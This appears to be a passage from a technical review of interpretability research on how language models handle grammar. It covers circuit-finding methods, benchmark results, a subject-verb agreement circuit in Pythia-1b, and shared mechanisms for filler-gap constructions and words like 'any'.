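The units here are neurons, but the best-known version, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, uses transcoder features instead. The transcoders stand in for the MLPs, so the graph runs from the input words through features to the output. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open library that builds these graphs and lets users intervene on the features. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

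Wu and Barez object that a transcoder may not compute its output the way the model does, so the graph may describe the transcoder rather than the model. Researchers can test this by intervening in the original model, but only for the features they choose to test.

Attribution graphs don't need minimal pairs. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues tested whether agreement circuits get worse when the search uses only one sentence of each pair. They compared every activation with zero instead of with its value on the other sentence, and the neuron circuits were still small, with good faithfulness. They still used pairs to evaluate the circuits.

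This is useful for behaviours for which nobody knows how to write a good contrast, but the result can be less specific. Comparing "key" with "keys" cancels out everything the two sentences share and leaves what relates to number. A graph for "are" alone can also contain the units that make any verb likely at this point.

### Searching for a variable instead of a part

ACDC and the attribution methods return parts and leave their meaning open. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a meaning, such as "the subject is plural", and looks for the place where the model stores it. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, use the one-dimensional form:

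new activity = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is the activity at some layer and position when the model reads "The key to the cabinet", s is the activity at the same layer and position when it reads "The keys to the cabinet", and a is a unit vector. The dot products b·a and s·a are the components of b and s along a. The intervention replaces b's component along a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged.

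We can check this by hand with two-dimensional vectors. Let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (3, −1). Then b·a = 2.2 and s·a = 1.0, so the intervention adds −1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to b, giving (0.28, 1.04). The component of b along a is now 1.0, the same as that of s, and its component perpendicular to a is unchanged.

The researchers find a by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. They adjust a until the intervention makes the model continue the first sentence as it would the second, here with "are". Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each layer and for each position from the first contrasting word onwards. They then measured how much more likely the swapped continuation became on 400 sentences per construction. The variable can best be controlled at the layers and positions where this effect is largest.

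*MIB* reports that DAS did best on the part of the benchmark where methods must find a given variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than the plain coordinates of the model's activity.

But a researcher has to name the variable and supply pairs that differ in it, and a successful search doesn't prove that the name is right. For example, the position signal in GPT-2 turned out to encode the order of the names, not the distance between the mentions of "John". Order and distance always change together within a template, so DAS would have found a direction under either name. The direction may also fit the training vocabulary better than it fits the grammar.

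### How often do the programs find the right circuit?

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, and circuits that people found by hand may contain mistakes. *InterpBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known program with a known circuit. On these models, ACDC was clearly better than an older method that learns which parts to mask, and statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG.

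*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) reports each method's median score across 16 of these models. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC reaches 0.959 and EAP-IG 0.910. The paper's own method, which trains a neural network on solved cases to recognise circuit edges in new ones, reaches 0.902. The scores are high, but each model carries out a single algorithm and does little else. According to *InterpBench*, passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a method that fails it will not give faithful results on large language models.

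*MIB* covers real models, so it has to score faithfulness instead of correctness. For each method, it takes circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1, so a score of 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. The table shows a selection, with a separate *InterpBench* score in the last column, where higher is better.

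| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | *InterpBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activity | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | – | – |

The methods have almost no room to improve on indirect objects by this measure. The science questions are harder, and both versions of EAP-IG do worse on them than plain EAP, which they were meant to improve. The "stable edges" entry re-scores the edges on many resamples of the data and drops those that sometimes help and sometimes hurt. It did very well on most tasks but scored 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where plain EAP scored 0.09. No method is best on every task. RelP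 was not in the competition table, but Arora and colleagues found it the best attribution method when they ran it on *MIB*.

A second *MIB* score adds up faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better. A combination of four methods scored highest on indirect objects in GPT-2, at 2.43. Scores this far above 1 mean that the circuits favor the right name more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when a search leaves out the negative name movers. The distance score is therefore better for a researcher who wants to know how the model works.

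### Neurons or features, continued

All of these programs need a list of units before they can start, and the argument over neurons and features revived in 2026. Arora and colleagues suggest that their neuron circuits for agreement were so small because the nonlinear step inside the MLP makes training tend to align what the model represents with individual neurons. The circuits are still too large for a person to read easily, and their size doesn't show how readable single neurons are.

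In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had earlier helped develop ways of studying single neurons at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood and that researchers gave up on them because they misread their evidence. The most famous tangled neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when the architecture included later improvements and the size and training data stayed the same.

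Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if we count positive and negative activations separately, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the DAS study above, considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

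Measurements followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons at each token raised prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then examined how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase within 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These counts cover everything a model does at a token, so a circuit for agreement alone could be much smaller.

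*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron appears to mix unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

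This helps circuit analysis, since a component's role in a circuit depends on what it adds. Existing automatic descriptions mostly summarise what activates a neuron, so they can miss what it adds. The one for this neuron doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so an explanation may have to mention a lot of them even if each is readable.

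A neuron that is active for both plural nouns and legal citations could still have a clear role in subject-verb agreement if it makes plural verbs more likely in both cases.

### What the researcher still supplies

A person has to choose the task for each of these programs. ACDC will find a circuit for any set of sentence pairs, even if the pairs differ in something other than what the researcher meant to test. It cannot detect, for example, that a model can solve the "indirect object" templates by spotting a repeated name.

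The researcher also chooses the metric and the replacement activity, and these choices can matter more than the algorithm. For indirect objects in GPT-2, *MIB* reports a distance of 0.03 for plain EAP when it scores edges using replacement activity from the paired sentence, and 0.29 when it uses an average.

A person also has to choose the cut-off. Attribution gives every edge a score, but the scores don't determine where the circuit ends. *MIB* avoids this choice by testing nine sizes, which is fine for comparing methods, but anyone describing a single circuit has to pick a size. ACDC's threshold τ and the 0.5% limit in attribution graphs are similar choices.

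Finally, the output is a list of parts with numbers attached. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand, and the search then found 257 neurons automatically. Each already had a machine-written description. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

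## How does a model make a verb agree with its subject?

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues published the fullest account so far of an agreement circuit. As in the study of the Dallas question, they searched automatically, then selected by hand. They reduced the main route from subject to verb in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond to a plural subject, the head carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, and the other eight neurons make the matching verb form more or less likely.

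### From "keys" to "are"

The ten subject neurons lie in layers 1 to 12. Yao and colleagues describe them as plural detectors. To check this, they measured the neurons' activations on 447 nouns, each in the singular and the plural, and on 144 other words such as verbs and adverbs. Neuron 3793 in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words. The other nine show the same pattern. Six of the ten distinguish plurals from singulars more strongly than any other neuron in their layer.

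None of these neurons responds specifically to singular nouns. They activate about as strongly at "key" as at an adverb, so this end of the circuit represents a singular subject only by the absence of a plural signal.

Head 13.7 (L13 H7 in the paper's notation) then moves the grammatical number from "keys" to "cabinet". The head can move information in 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction that carries number. Swapping the activity along that direction had 71% of the effect of changing the subject, compared with 68% for swapping the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened the model's preference for the original verb form, so for agreement the head passes on a single value.

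The eight neurons at "cabinet" are in the last two layers. Three of them help the model choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. It raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". Neuron 4146 in the same layer does the reverse, and neuron 6888 also supports singular verbs. The circuit therefore has separate neurons for singular verbs, but not for singular subjects.

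The other five neurons all lower the score of the right verb relative to the wrong one. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects. Ablating all five raises the average gap between the two verbs' scores by about a quarter, from 3.48 to 4.34. These neurons resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2, but their purpose here is unclear.

### How much of the agreement does the circuit control?

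Yao and colleagues combine two measures. Necessity is the share of the gap that mean ablation removes. Sufficiency is the share of the difference between two paired sentences that swapping accounts for. G is the average gap on the original sentences. The original sentence's verb counts as the right one for both sentences in a pair, so the gap on the other sentence is negative.

necessity = (G − gap after mean ablation) / G

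sufficiency = (G − gap after swapping) / (G − gap on the other sentence)

For the 19 components together, the gap falls from 3.48 to 0.76 under mean ablation and to −2.29 under swapping:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

If the logarithms are natural, ablating the circuit takes the right verb from about 32 times as likely as the wrong one to about twice as likely, and after the swap the wrong verb is about ten times as likely as the right one.

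Swapping head 13.7 alone scores 67% and 68% on the two measures. The subject neurons act largely through this head, so swapping them as well adds little, and the whole circuit's scores are weak evidence about those ten neurons. A more informative test intervenes only on the 31 or so top-ranked neurons at the subject, which include those ten, and this is enough to reach 50% on both measures.

Yao and colleagues compared the circuit with a larger set they call the scope, which consists of all the MLP neurons in layers 1–12 at the subject, head 13.7, and all the MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. The scope contains about 115,000 neurons and scores 83% and 88%, only five points more than the circuit on each measure. They also left the circuit alone and gave every other neuron in the scope its activity from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap hardly changed,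 going from 3.48 to 3.54.

This is good evidence that the 18 neurons are the ones that matter within the scope, but the scope leaves out part of the mechanism, including head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition, which also carry number. When Yao and colleagues used the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons from all positions, together with the relevant heads, necessity rose to about 98% and sufficiency to about 99%.

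The percentages are not comparable with faithfulness scores because both tests leave the rest of the model running. Yao and colleagues preferred sufficiency because it is hard to say what "everything else" should include when the circuit is a single head. However, a circuit can be highly sufficient and still depend on many components that do the same thing in both sentences.

### Which other sentences does it cover?

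The researchers found the circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase and only 16 different subject nouns, all of them words for people. They then tested it on other sentences:

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
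| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Natural text | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | – | 42% |

The natural sentences are 80 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Yao and colleagues wrote the opposite-number version of each by hand. New words made little difference either. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms.

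They also swapped activity between sentence types. Activity from sentences with relative clauses controlled the verb after a prepositional phrase with a sufficiency of at least 95%. Activity from simple sentences reached only 53–59% in the other types. A likely reason is that in a simple sentence starting "The guard", the subject is the last word before the verb, so the model does not have to copy information about whether it is singular or plural from an earlier word.

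The circuit fails most clearly when an adverb comes before the verb. With "often" there, swapping the circuit moves the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, when it should move to −3.87. The model still handles these sentences well, so other components must be producing the agreement. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight late neurons may be specific to predictions right after a noun phrase. The last word doesn't have to be a noun, because the circuit does well after "The guard that the doctor liked", so the neurons may depend on the whole subject phrase having just ended. One could test this by keeping the earlier part of the circuit and searching for new neurons at the adverb. No search on the original sentences would have revealed the problem, because somebody had to think of adding an adverb.

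### The circuit changed after the model had learned agreement

Pythia-1b trained for 143,000 steps. Its early preference for singular verbs was still there at step 512, but by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through, it got both sentences right in 99.0% of the pairs. The behaviour changed little after that, with accuracy at 94.8% and a slightly larger average gap at the end of training. The circuit changed a great deal:

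| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The second column gives the estimated number of top-ranked neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. Each head's figure is the lower of its two scores.

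Many neurons stayed important during training, but the attention head that carried their effect changed. Of the 21 subject neurons needed at step 18,000, 18 were still needed at the end. To find which head carried a neuron's effect, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activity while holding fixed what one head read from the subject's position, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The effect went mainly through head 15.7 early in training and mainly through head 13.7 at the end.

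Ten smaller models, trained from different random starting points, also learned agreement early, and most of their circuits shrank afterwards. The leading head changed in six of the ten. Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they haven't tested this. An analysis of Pythia-1b at step 2,000 would have found hundreds of neurons and two heads in layer 15, an accurate description of the model at that point.

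### What the researchers did by hand

Yao and colleagues report the judgement calls they made in choosing the 18 neurons. From their earlier results, they concluded that one head moved most of the number information between tokens and that MLPs passed it from layer to layer. They then ranked the neurons with RelP, took a set of promising ones and added a few by hand. To find these extra neurons, they used an earlier DAS analysis, which had found a direction for number in each layer, and looked for neurons whose output pointed along the next layer's direction.

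This gave them 21 candidates. They left out each neuron in turn, measured necessity and sufficiency again, and dropped the neuron that mattered least. They did this three times. They kept the five neurons that oppose agreement because they wanted to describe the mechanism the model actually has. A program that only maximised the gap would have removed those five.

Yao and colleagues also used judgement in deciding what the circuit should cover. They excluded both occurrences of "the" after checking that the components there had little effect. They also excluded the first MLP, in layer 0, although mean-ablating it at the subject lowered the log probability of the right verb by 0.82. Mean-ablating the layer 5 MLP there made almost no difference. They suspect that the first MLP constructs the number information and that their circuit only transports it. If so, the model has already partly done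 the first of the three jobs, registering the subject's number, before the circuit begins.

An automatic search could have done much of the localisation. All 18 neurons are among the top 35 in the RelP ranking, and ranking every MLP neuron at one position takes about 40 seconds on a single graphics processor. But the ranking does not show where to cut the list, or that the neurons form two groups, one on each side of a single attention head. This grouping is a large part of why the circuit is readable. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 individual connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to reach 80% faithfulness on agreement.

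Other choices might have led to a different circuit that works just as well. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC repeatedly on agreement in five Pythia models, using nouns of different frequencies. Two searches on nouns of similar frequency shared on average 78% of their combined edges in Pythia-1b, and only 59% in the larger Pythia-1.4b. Yet circuits found with common and rarer nouns worked almost equally well on each other's sentences, with accuracy differing by at most two percentage points. These edges connect whole heads and MLPs, so the result does not prove that another set of 18 neurons would work as well, but it does make it risky to treat any one circuit as the only correct answer.

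Yao and colleagues write that they could work this way because they studied only one phenomenon, and that they have no general procedure for other tasks. They studied only English, but Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* that languages with verb agreement partly share the attention heads involved.

### What does "plural detector" leave unexplained?

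The label may be an overstatement even for single words. Every plural subject in the test sentences, including the natural ones, ends in "-s", and so do the plurals that the researchers extracted automatically to check the label. A neuron that responds to nouns with this ending would do nearly as well on these examples as one that responds to plurality. Testing "the children" would help to distinguish the two, as would testing "these sheep", where the noun itself does not show its number.

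A larger gap is how the model identifies which noun is the subject. The ten neurons' label doesn't restrict them to subjects, so in "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns are plural, they should be active at "cabinets" as well as "keys". Something later has to select the number of "keys". Yao and colleagues measured where head 13.7 picks up the subject's number. About twice as much of the effect came from the subject as from the preposition, and almost none came from the second noun. But only the subject changes within each pair of examples, so this experiment cannot show whether the head also picks up the second noun's number.

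In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues traced the components that direct attention to "Mary" rather than "John". The agreement circuit has no counterpart to these components. Minimal pairs that change only the subject's number are poorly suited to finding one, because both sentences in a pair have the same structure, as they did in the GPT-2 study. A better pair would keep the same words but change which noun is the subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet" and "The cabinet near the keys".

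A crude rule might also be enough to pass most of the tests. Singular nouns produce no plural signal, so a head that collected plural signals from all earlier words would seldom go wrong. In the test sentences with relative clauses, the second noun is always singular. In those with prepositions, the second noun can be plural, but it is usually the last word before the verb, so the head would only have to ignore its own position. "The guard that the doctors liked" would be a harder test because the plural noun is neither the subject nor the last word.

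The model's mistakes fit the idea that it does not separate the two nouns perfectly. At the end of training, its errors were on sentences where the second noun had the opposite number from the subject. Linguists call this agreement attraction, and people make the same kind of mistake. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models generally do worse when such a noun comes between the subject and the verb, which may mean they rely on more specific patterns instead of a general rule. The model's 94.8% accuracy rules out the simplest pattern, agreement with the nearest noun, because half of the second nouns would have led to the wrong verb.

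Marks and colleagues found features that could help identify the subject. They studied sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees" in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and labelled the features in each circuit by hand. In both models, some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect where a prepositional phrase or relative clause begins or ends, and carry the subject's number to the end of that phrase or clause, where the model predicts the verb.

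Gemma also has features that track the number of a whole noun phrase. They become active at its main noun and stay active until the phrase ends. Such a feature could preserve the information that "girls" is plural while the model processes "the teacher", much as unit 1150 in the older LSTM stayed active from the subject to the verb.

Both models use largely the same features after a prepositional phrase as after a relative clause, which is consistent with how well the Pythia-1b circuit transfers between the two. These features overlap less with the circuit for a verb inside the clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearer noun is the subject. Yao and colleagues did not test their circuit on that case, so their results don't show whether the same head can switch to the other noun.

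These feature circuits are less complete than their labels make them seem. To keep the hand labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues chose small circuits of 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some nodes are error terms, which nobody can label. Marks and colleagues also note that different annotators might label the same features differently. The label "detects the end of a relative clause" raises the same problem as "plural detector", because recognising where a clause ends is itself a grammatical task that needs an explanation.

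### When two singular names make a plural

A subject can be plural without containing a plural noun. "Alice and Bob" takes "walk", though each name alone would take "walks", so a neuron that detects plural nouns wouldn't help the model choose the verb. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, used subjects like these to look for an agreement circuit in GPT-2 small. Africa ranked the model's 144 attention heads by the effect of patching them, then added heads to the circuit from the top of the list as long as they improved accuracy.

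When the subject was a single name, a circuit of 12 attention heads chose the right verb form 65% of the time, close to GPT-2's 70%. For "Alice and Bob", the search expanded the circuit to 23 heads, but its accuracy was only 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 88% for GPT-2. With negation, pronouns, past tense and the other variations combined, the circuit needed 125 heads, most of those in the model, to reach 80%, while GPT-2 was always right.

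The good result for single names is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because "walks" is the right answer every time. A circuit that always preferred "walks" would score well without detecting whether the subject is singular or plural. The paired scoring that Yao and colleagues used avoids this problem. Some of Africa's other variations do not test agreement either. After "Alice does not", the right form is "walk", and it would be the same if the subject were plural.

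Africa suggests that the plural circuit may have failed because the search covered only attention heads, or because it added them one at a time and could miss heads that work together. The first explanation is plausible because 18 of the 19 components in the Pythia-1b circuit are MLP neurons. Adding the MLPs to the search would test that explanation.

Africa labeled the 12 heads by looking at their attention patterns on four short sentences, "Alice walks", "Alice and Bob walk" and an ungrammatical version of each. One head attends to "and", so Africa calls it "conjunction-tracking". Others attend strongly from the verb to "Alice" and are labeled "subject anchors". But Africa acknowledges that these heads may only be attending to the first word of the text, which in all four sentences is also the subject. Checking whether they still attend to "Alice" in "Surprisingly, Alice walks" would help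 distinguish the two explanations. The study used sentences like this to measure accuracy, but didn't examine the heads on them because checking each head by eye took too long.

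## Do questions, relative clauses and words like "any" share a mechanism?

In Pythia-1b, largely the same circuit handles agreement after a prepositional phrase and after a relative clause. Linguists also group sentences that look far less alike, and researchers have tested whether language models use the same parts to process all the sentences in such a group.

One group consists of sentences with a filler-gap dependency. This links a word or phrase near the front, the filler, to a later place where something is missing, the gap. In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who" and the gap comes after "liked", where the object would normally be. A minimal pair changes the filler, and the right continuation changes with it:

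- "I know who the man liked" → "."
- "I know that the man liked" → "him"

The other group contains negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that sound wrong in a plain positive sentence. Something else in the sentence, the licensor, has to allow them:

- "No student has" → "any"
- "The student has" → "some"

Many linguistic theories treat the relation between filler and gap as the same in all filler-gap sentences. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026), adults also show similar patterns when they process different types of these sentences.

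The licensors of "any" are a more varied set. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) lists negation, questions, comparatives, conditionals and "only", among others. One influential proposal is that licensors create a downward monotone context, which *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) defines as one that allows inferences from a general term to a particular one. "No student owns a dog" implies "No student owns a poodle", but "The student owns a dog" does not imply "The student owns a poodle". The proposal is only approximate, because questions allow "any" without fitting the definition. Words like "any" also differ in where they can appear. "Ever" is fine in a question, while "either", as in "She does not drink milk either", needs negation. There was therefore less reason to expect a single mechanism for this group.

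### One direction for seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues studied seven filler-gap constructions. Each example in the table ends with the word or punctuation mark they tested as the continuation. The counts come from a corpus of 16,622 English sentences, and the two kinds of embedded question share one count.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him | 308 |
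| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him | (same) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it | 6 |
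| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

They used DAS to find directions in the residual stream that control whether the model expects a gap. The score comes from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks:

score = log( p(him) / p(.) before the intervention × p(.) / p(him) after it )

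If "him" is 20 times as likely as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 5 times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is log(20 × 5), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. An intervention with no effect scores 0.

In the first experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on all the constructions but one, then tested it on the omitted one and on two controls. The first control was agreement across a similar distance ("The boy that the man liked is"). The second used the same continuations as the filler-gap pairs, but the verb determined which one fit, since a full stop can follow "ran" while "liked" needs an object. In sentences with one clause, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the omitted constructions than on either control, at every position. The main results come from Pythia-1.4b, and two larger Pythia models behaved similarly.

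The transfer depended partly on whether the sentences were about people or things, a difference that plays no part in the usual accounts of filler-gap structure. Each template had a version about people ("who", "him") and one about things ("what", "it"). At the verb, scores averaged about 9.1 and were about 4.3 higher when the training and test sentences were both about people or both about things than when they differed. Including the tested construction in the training set made no significant difference at the verb. Since the words change along with the meaning, the direction may partly respond to particular words such as "who".

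The researchers then trained directions on one construction at a time to see which constructions transfer to which. Directions from other constructions tended to work well on rare constructions. Directions from frequent constructions tended to work well on others, though this second trend was weaker. Pseudo-clefts received a lot of transfer, and embedded questions provided a lot. But relative clauses, the most frequent construction, transferred poorly to others, and topicalization, one of the rarest, received little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these two constructions resemble the rest. As they had predicted, similar constructions shared more overall, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of similarity and frequency with much confidence.

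Transfer was weak across clause boundaries. The researchers took directions from one-clause sentences and applied them to sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked at "who the nurse", where the model cannot yet tell that a second clause is coming. The effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually up to "liked". The model may therefore start and finish the dependency in the same way in both kinds of sentence but carry the filler differently between those points. The drop may also have occurred because the directions for the first verb came from verbs like "liked", which behave differently from "said".

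### Three attention heads

Two constructions could use different heads to write similar directions into the residual stream, so Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched individual heads and MLPs on the same seven constructions. In Pythia-1b, which has 128 heads, the same few heads stood out at the last word in every construction, particularly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. The early MLPs process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLPs turn it into a prediction. The three heads also scored highly on 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had heads that were shared across constructions.

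As a control, Kumon and Yanaka used "Paris is the capital of", where replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should change the next word from "France" to "Italy". The distance is similar, but different components were important, so the three heads do not simply carry any information across that distance. This control provides little evidence about other kinds of grammar, for which agreement is a more useful comparison. In the same model, agreement relies mainly on head 13.7, which suggests a separate route.

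Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors of up to 1.5 and tested the model on the BLiMP benchmark of minimal pairs. Accuracy on filler-gap pairs rose or was already near its maximum, with one exception. Accuracy also rose for types of gap that they had not used to find the heads, such as missing subjects. This is good evidence that the heads matter beyond the original templates.

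However, accuracy also improved on negative polarity items, on reflexives and other pronouns, and on agreement when a distracting noun came before the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may capture hierarchical structure more generally, so "filler-gap heads" would be too narrow a label. The agreement circuit had no known component that identifies the subject. These heads might identify it, but neither study tested this.

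Frequency affects how quickly the mechanism develops. In the residual stream of Pythia-1b, scores for embedded questions were close to their final values by training step 4,000, but scores for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. By the end of training, both constructions used the same heads. Embedded questions are about 50 times as common as pseudo-clefts by the counts in the table. (Kumon and Yanaka give a ratio of 15, which fits clefts instead.) Boguraev and colleagues proposed that rare constructions depend on mechanisms the model first develops for common ones, which would also explain why it learns the rare ones slowly.

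### Is there a common signal for "any"?

Kumon and Yanaka ran the same patching experiments on eight contexts that license "any" and "ever", including "no", "only", conditionals, questions and superlatives. This time, the important components varied by context. After "no", the information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts. For conditionals and superlatives, different attention layers and MLPs had the largest effects. They concluded that no single mechanism, such as one that detects downward monotone contexts, handles all of these cases. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* had argued for such a mechanism in an older LSTM model, but its evidence came from probes, not interventions.

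Some variation is inevitable because the licensors occur in different places. For "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", *CausalGym* traced the effect of "no" in Pythia-1b to "that" in the early layers, then to "has", and finally to "landed". "Has the actor sold any" contains no "that" for the information to pass through. But different routes could still end in the same signal, which a comparison of heads might miss.

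*Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026) looked for such a signal in the residual stream. Tang averaged the activity just before the object in sentences with negation, questions and conditionals, and subtracted the average for sentences that do not allow "any". The difference is a direction, which Tang removed at every layer and position. In all 11 models that passed an initial check, this reduced negation's effect on "any" by 21–76%, more than removing random directions did. In eight of them, it also reduced the combined effect of "only", "the first to" and "regret", none of which Tang had used to build the direction.

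These models therefore seem to have a partly shared signal that "any" is allowed, even if different heads contribute to it in different sentences. That would be compatible with the patching results, but Tang calls the test exploratory and used none of the models that Kumon and Yanaka studied. Running both analyses on the same model would show whether the findings are consistent.

### What happens when the words change?

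DAS learns its direction from examples, so it can overfit to them. *CausalGym* replaced the real continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and DAS still found directions that produced them. Across 29 tasks in Pythia-1b, DAS had an average score of 10.74, compared with 3.66 for directions from a simple probe. When *CausalGym* corrected for the scores on arbitrary words, DAS scored 3.34, below the probe's 4.24. DAS even found some effect in an untrained model.

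*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the related concern that the variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. Kumon and Yanaka tested this by training DAS on one vocabulary and evaluating it on sentences with entirely different words. The directions it found in the residual stream generalised poorly, while patching gave nearly the same map of important components for both vocabularies. DAS agreed better with patching when they trained it on the outputs of single heads, but its scores were still lower on the new words. The new sentences also followed a different template, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

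Patching has an advantage here because it requires no training and copies the complete activity from a partner sentence that contains the same new words. Its stability shows that the same heads matter for both vocabularies, but these heads could still represent the filler differently depending on the words.

The result makes the exact amounts of transfer in the earlier study less certain, and so also the ranking of sources and recipients. Boguraev and colleagues used the same kinds of nouns and verbs in all their templates, so a direction tied to those words could transfer from questions to clefts and still fail on new vocabulary. It is also unclear whether a single direction represents "there is a filler" for all words.

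The main conclusion is safer because the agreement control contained similar words but showed much less transfer, so familiar vocabulary alone cannot explain why filler-gap constructions transfer to one another. The patching results, which don't rely on a learned direction, also point to shared parts. But Kumon and Yanaka patched within each construction and then compared the maps. A stronger test would insert a head's output from a question into a cleft, using words that were in neither method's data. If the cleft then behaved as the question would, the head would be carrying an interchangeable signal, as well as being important in both constructions.

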